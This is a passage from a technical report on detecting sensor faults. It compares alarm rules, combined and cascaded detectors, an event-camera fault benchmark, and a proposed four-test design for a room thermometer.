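A looser rule requires M alarms among the last N decisions. Abraham (2025), in *Randomizing a Sliding M-of-N Detector to Control False Alarm Rate*, gives figures for a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At one decision a second, requiring two alarms in five decisions gives a false alarm about every three days, and requiring three gives one about every five years. Both rules tolerate gaps between alarms, but neither can report a fault that raises only one alarm.

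Waiting helps less than these figures suggest, because false alarms often come in runs. A review of hospital monitoring, *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), reports that a 15-second delay cut false blood-oxygen alarms by 60%. In another study it covers, delays of 2 and 5 seconds would have cut alarms by 25% and 49%. If errors had been independent from second to second, these delays would have removed almost all false alarms.

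Overlapping windows cause a similar problem, because one spike can raise an alarm in every window that contains it. Alarms count as separate evidence only if they come from windows that don't overlap.

### Running detectors in sequence or training a combiner

Detectors can also run in sequence, with one correcting the data for the next. Sharma and colleagues replaced readings that looked faulty with estimates from a neighbouring sensor, then passed the corrected series to a second method. For weak noise lasting 2,000 readings, the hidden Markov model's detection rate rose from 68% to 70%. But for weak noise lasting half an hour, the one-step forecast's rate fell from 37.3% to 25.4%. The first method can also mistake healthy readings for faults and replace them with bad estimates, which the second method may then flag.

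If examples of faults are available, engineers can instead train a small model to combine the scores. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, a trained combiner reached about 95% accuracy, well above the average and the maximum. Logistic regression did about as well as a more complex set of decision trees. For sensors, injected faults can supply the training examples, but the combiner may then learn the details of the injection instead of the signs of real faults.

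A trained combiner also has to handle missing scores, since a dropout can leave some detectors with no input. *Fusion Under Component Failure* found that a combiner's built-in handling of missing values was harmful unless the combiner had been trained on data with missing values. It also found that removing two versions of one detector did not change the AUROC, because their errors were too similar to those of the remaining detectors.

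### Three branches for an event camera

The most detailed test of combined detectors on graded sensor faults uses event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete images. *VMEM-φ* (Rana, Tripathi and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a detector, Multi-Descriptor Deviation (MDD), and a benchmark, Gen1-C, which adds six kinds of fault at five severities to 302 driving recordings.

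The camera feeds a spiking neural network. Each unit in such a network builds up an internal value, called the membrane potential, and sends a pulse when that value crosses a threshold. MDD takes its measurements from these values and fits three branches to clean data alone:

- The residual branch computes the mean, variance and kurtosis of each channel's values, then measures what 64 principal components fail to reconstruct.
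- The deep-layer branch computes a Mahalanobis distance from the deepest monitored layer. It treats distances that are too small as abnormal too, which helps with faults that remove variation.
- The spatial branch measures how unevenly activity is spread across the image, and whether any patch stays unusually flat from frame to frame.

MDD standardises each of the three scores using other clean recordings, then takes the largest. The table gives AUROCs at the highest severity. Each score is averaged over 64 frames (3.2 seconds), except in the last column.

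| Fault | Residual | Deep layer | Spatial | All three | All three, one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant count added to some pixels | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Timing errors | 0.805 | 0.851 | 0.648 | 0.886 | 0.863 |
| Too many or too few events | 0.507 | 0.763 | 0.938 | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| Blanked regions | 0.455 | 0.473 | 0.992 | 0.987 | 0.963 |
| Brief floods of events | 0.891 | 0.787 | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.551 |
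| Swapped polarity | 0.583 | 0.512 | 0.558 | 0.568 | 0.545 |

Blanked regions are the closest match to dropouts filled with zeros, and only the spatial branch detects them. Without it, the combined AUROC falls from 0.987 to 0.478. The spatial branch alone does slightly better than the combination, at 0.992. The deep-layer branch adds almost nothing at this severity. It is the best single branch for timing errors, but removing it changes the combined result from 0.886 to 0.887.

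Detection of swapped polarity, which exchanges increases and decreases in brightness, stays near chance, with an AUROC of 0.568. The fault reduces the network's accuracy at its main task, finding cars and pedestrians, by only about 4%. In a different spiking network, MDD detected the same fault with an AUROC of 0.930, so the first network probably discarded most of the evidence of the fault.

The event floods are the closest match to short faults. At the highest severity, they cut the network's accuracy score from 0.341 to 0.003. Grouping 64 frames raises the AUROC for detecting them from 0.551 to 0.892, which Rana and colleagues attribute to a consistent signal building up over time.

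The labels may explain most of this rise. A recording has about 1,136 frames on average, and its 25 bursts last five frames each, so they affect at most 11% of the frames. But the test seems to count every frame as faulty. A detector that caught every affected frame and did no better than chance on the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.555, almost the same as the reported 0.551. If the bursts were randomly timed, about 79% of 64-frame windows would contain part of one, and the same calculation for windows would give an AUROC of 0.89.

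This suggests that MDD already detects the bursts in single frames, so an operator wouldn't need to wait 3.2 seconds. For weaker spikes, averaging 64 frames could hide the fault, so using the highest frame score would be better.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm here either. With the limit at the 95th percentile of clean scores, MDD catches every window with blanked regions but also flags 2.8% of clean windows, or about 760 false alarms a day. At the 99th percentile, false alarms fall to about 135 a day, but MDD catches only 0.8% of the faulty windows.

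The way MDD scales its scores may explain this collapse. Part of the spatial score is a percentile, which can't exceed 100% however severe the fault. If the alarm limit is above this maximum, that part can't raise an alarm by itself.

Rana and colleagues also compared several ways to combine the branches, and taking the maximum worked best on average. On single frames, MDD's AUROC averaged 0.809 over the six faults, compared with 0.624 for the best of six other detectors. Each test used only one kind of fault, and none of the six faults was a frozen image.

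### Checking the signal before its meaning

A cascade runs a cheap test first and rejects clearly bad inputs before they reach the rest of the network. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Halt the Hallucination*, use this approach for images, because a network can give a confident answer to an input that is only noise. Their method works like this:

1. Near the start of the network, it compares each value in the feature maps with its neighbours, using a filter called the Laplacian.
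2. It averages the size of the differences in each channel, takes logarithms, and averages the channels with the strongest response.
3. It rejects the image if this score is outside the range for clean images.
4. Further into the network, it checks whether the features point in the same direction as those of a known class. It ignores their size, which noise can inflate.
5. Only images that pass both checks reach the final classifier.

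In one dimension, the Laplacian of a reading is the previous reading plus the next one, minus twice the reading itself. For thermometer A's spike, this is 18.9 + 21.2 − 2 × 35.1, or −30.1 °C. For the healthy reading at that minute it is −0.1 °C, and for a frozen sensor it is 0. The first check is therefore well suited to spikes. However, a steady rise in temperature also gives 0, so a lower limit could wrongly flag the rise as a frozen sensor.

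Peng and colleagues simulated sensor failure by adding dead pixels and stripes to small photographs. The table gives FPR95, which here means the share of faulty inputs that a detector misses.

| Detector | Sensor failure | Fog and poor light | Transmission errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 40.13% | 66.76% | 78.45% |
| PALM, the strongest earlier method on sensor failure | 25.60% | 8.13% | 61.25% |
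| Cascade | 3.30% | 5.82% | 28.25% |

The cascade also reduced computation by about 32% on average in tests with unfamiliar images. A system that receives mostly healthy data would save less, because healthy inputs have to pass through the whole network.

The test covered damage visible within a single image. A frozen camera repeats a normal photograph, which should pass both checks. Detecting that fault would require an earlier check that compares successive frames or reads their timestamps.

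### A combination for the three faults

The following untested design for thermometer A illustrates how four simple tests can cover constant faults, dropouts and short faults. The false-alarm figures assume, as before, one reading a minute, half of healthy readings equal to the previous one, and correlations of 0.95 between successive readings and 0.9 between thermometers A and B.

| Test | Alarm when | False alarms a day |
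|---|---|---|
| Record check | no new message arrives for 90 seconds | close to 0 |
| Repetition | 15 readings in a row are equal | 0.04 |
| Rate of change | a reading differs from the last by more than 2.5 °C | 0.11 |
| Prediction from B | A is more than 4 residual deviations from its estimate | 0.09 |

The total is about 0.25 a day, or one false alarm every four days. Opening a window near A would add more.

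The record check has to run first, on the raw messages, before any software fills the gaps. After a gap, the rate test should also allow for the time since the last reading.

The next table shows when each fault in the original example would raise an alarm.

| Fault in A | First alarm | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout after minute 2 | 90 seconds after the last reading | record check |
| Spike to 35.1 °C at minute 4 | minute 4 | rate, prediction |
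| Stuck at 60 °C from minute 3 | minute 3 | rate, prediction |
| Frozen at 18 °C while the room warms | minute 6 | prediction |
| Frozen at 18 °C while the room stays at 18 °C | minute 16 | repetition |

The rate test and the prediction both catch large faults, but each has its own advantage. The rate test catches about 99% of 4 °C spikes, compared with about 72% for the prediction. When the sensor is stuck at 60 °C, the rate alarm lasts one reading, while the prediction alarm continues until the sensor recovers. Waiting for several alarms in a row could therefore make sense for the prediction, but not for the rate test.

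The pattern of alarms also helps to identify the fault. The prediction can't show whether A or B is wrong, but if A's readings repeat and B's don't, A is probably faulty, and software can replace its readings. If only the prediction check raises an alarm, the cause could be a slow drift or an open window, so it is safer to ask someone to check.

All four tests still miss one fault. Suppose A and B share a data logger that fails and holds both near 18 °C, with a little electrical noise. Messages keep arriving, the noise interrupts any run of equal readings, neither reading jumps, and the two thermometers agree. A low-variance test would catch this if the room's temperature normally varies, but not if it is very steady.

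A third thermometer with its own power supply and logger would help, as long as it doesn't fail too. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* tested groups of neighbouring rain gauges that became blocked on the same day. Kernel regression and the mixture model still worked quite well in many of these tests. But when five stations in a group at the edge of the network failed together, the mixture model had no useful information left.

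Data about the equipment can also reveal a shared cause of sensor faults. In the Berkeley laboratory data that Sharma and colleagues studied, the sensors reported their battery voltage, so a voltage limit could have triggered an alarm even though the sensors failed together.
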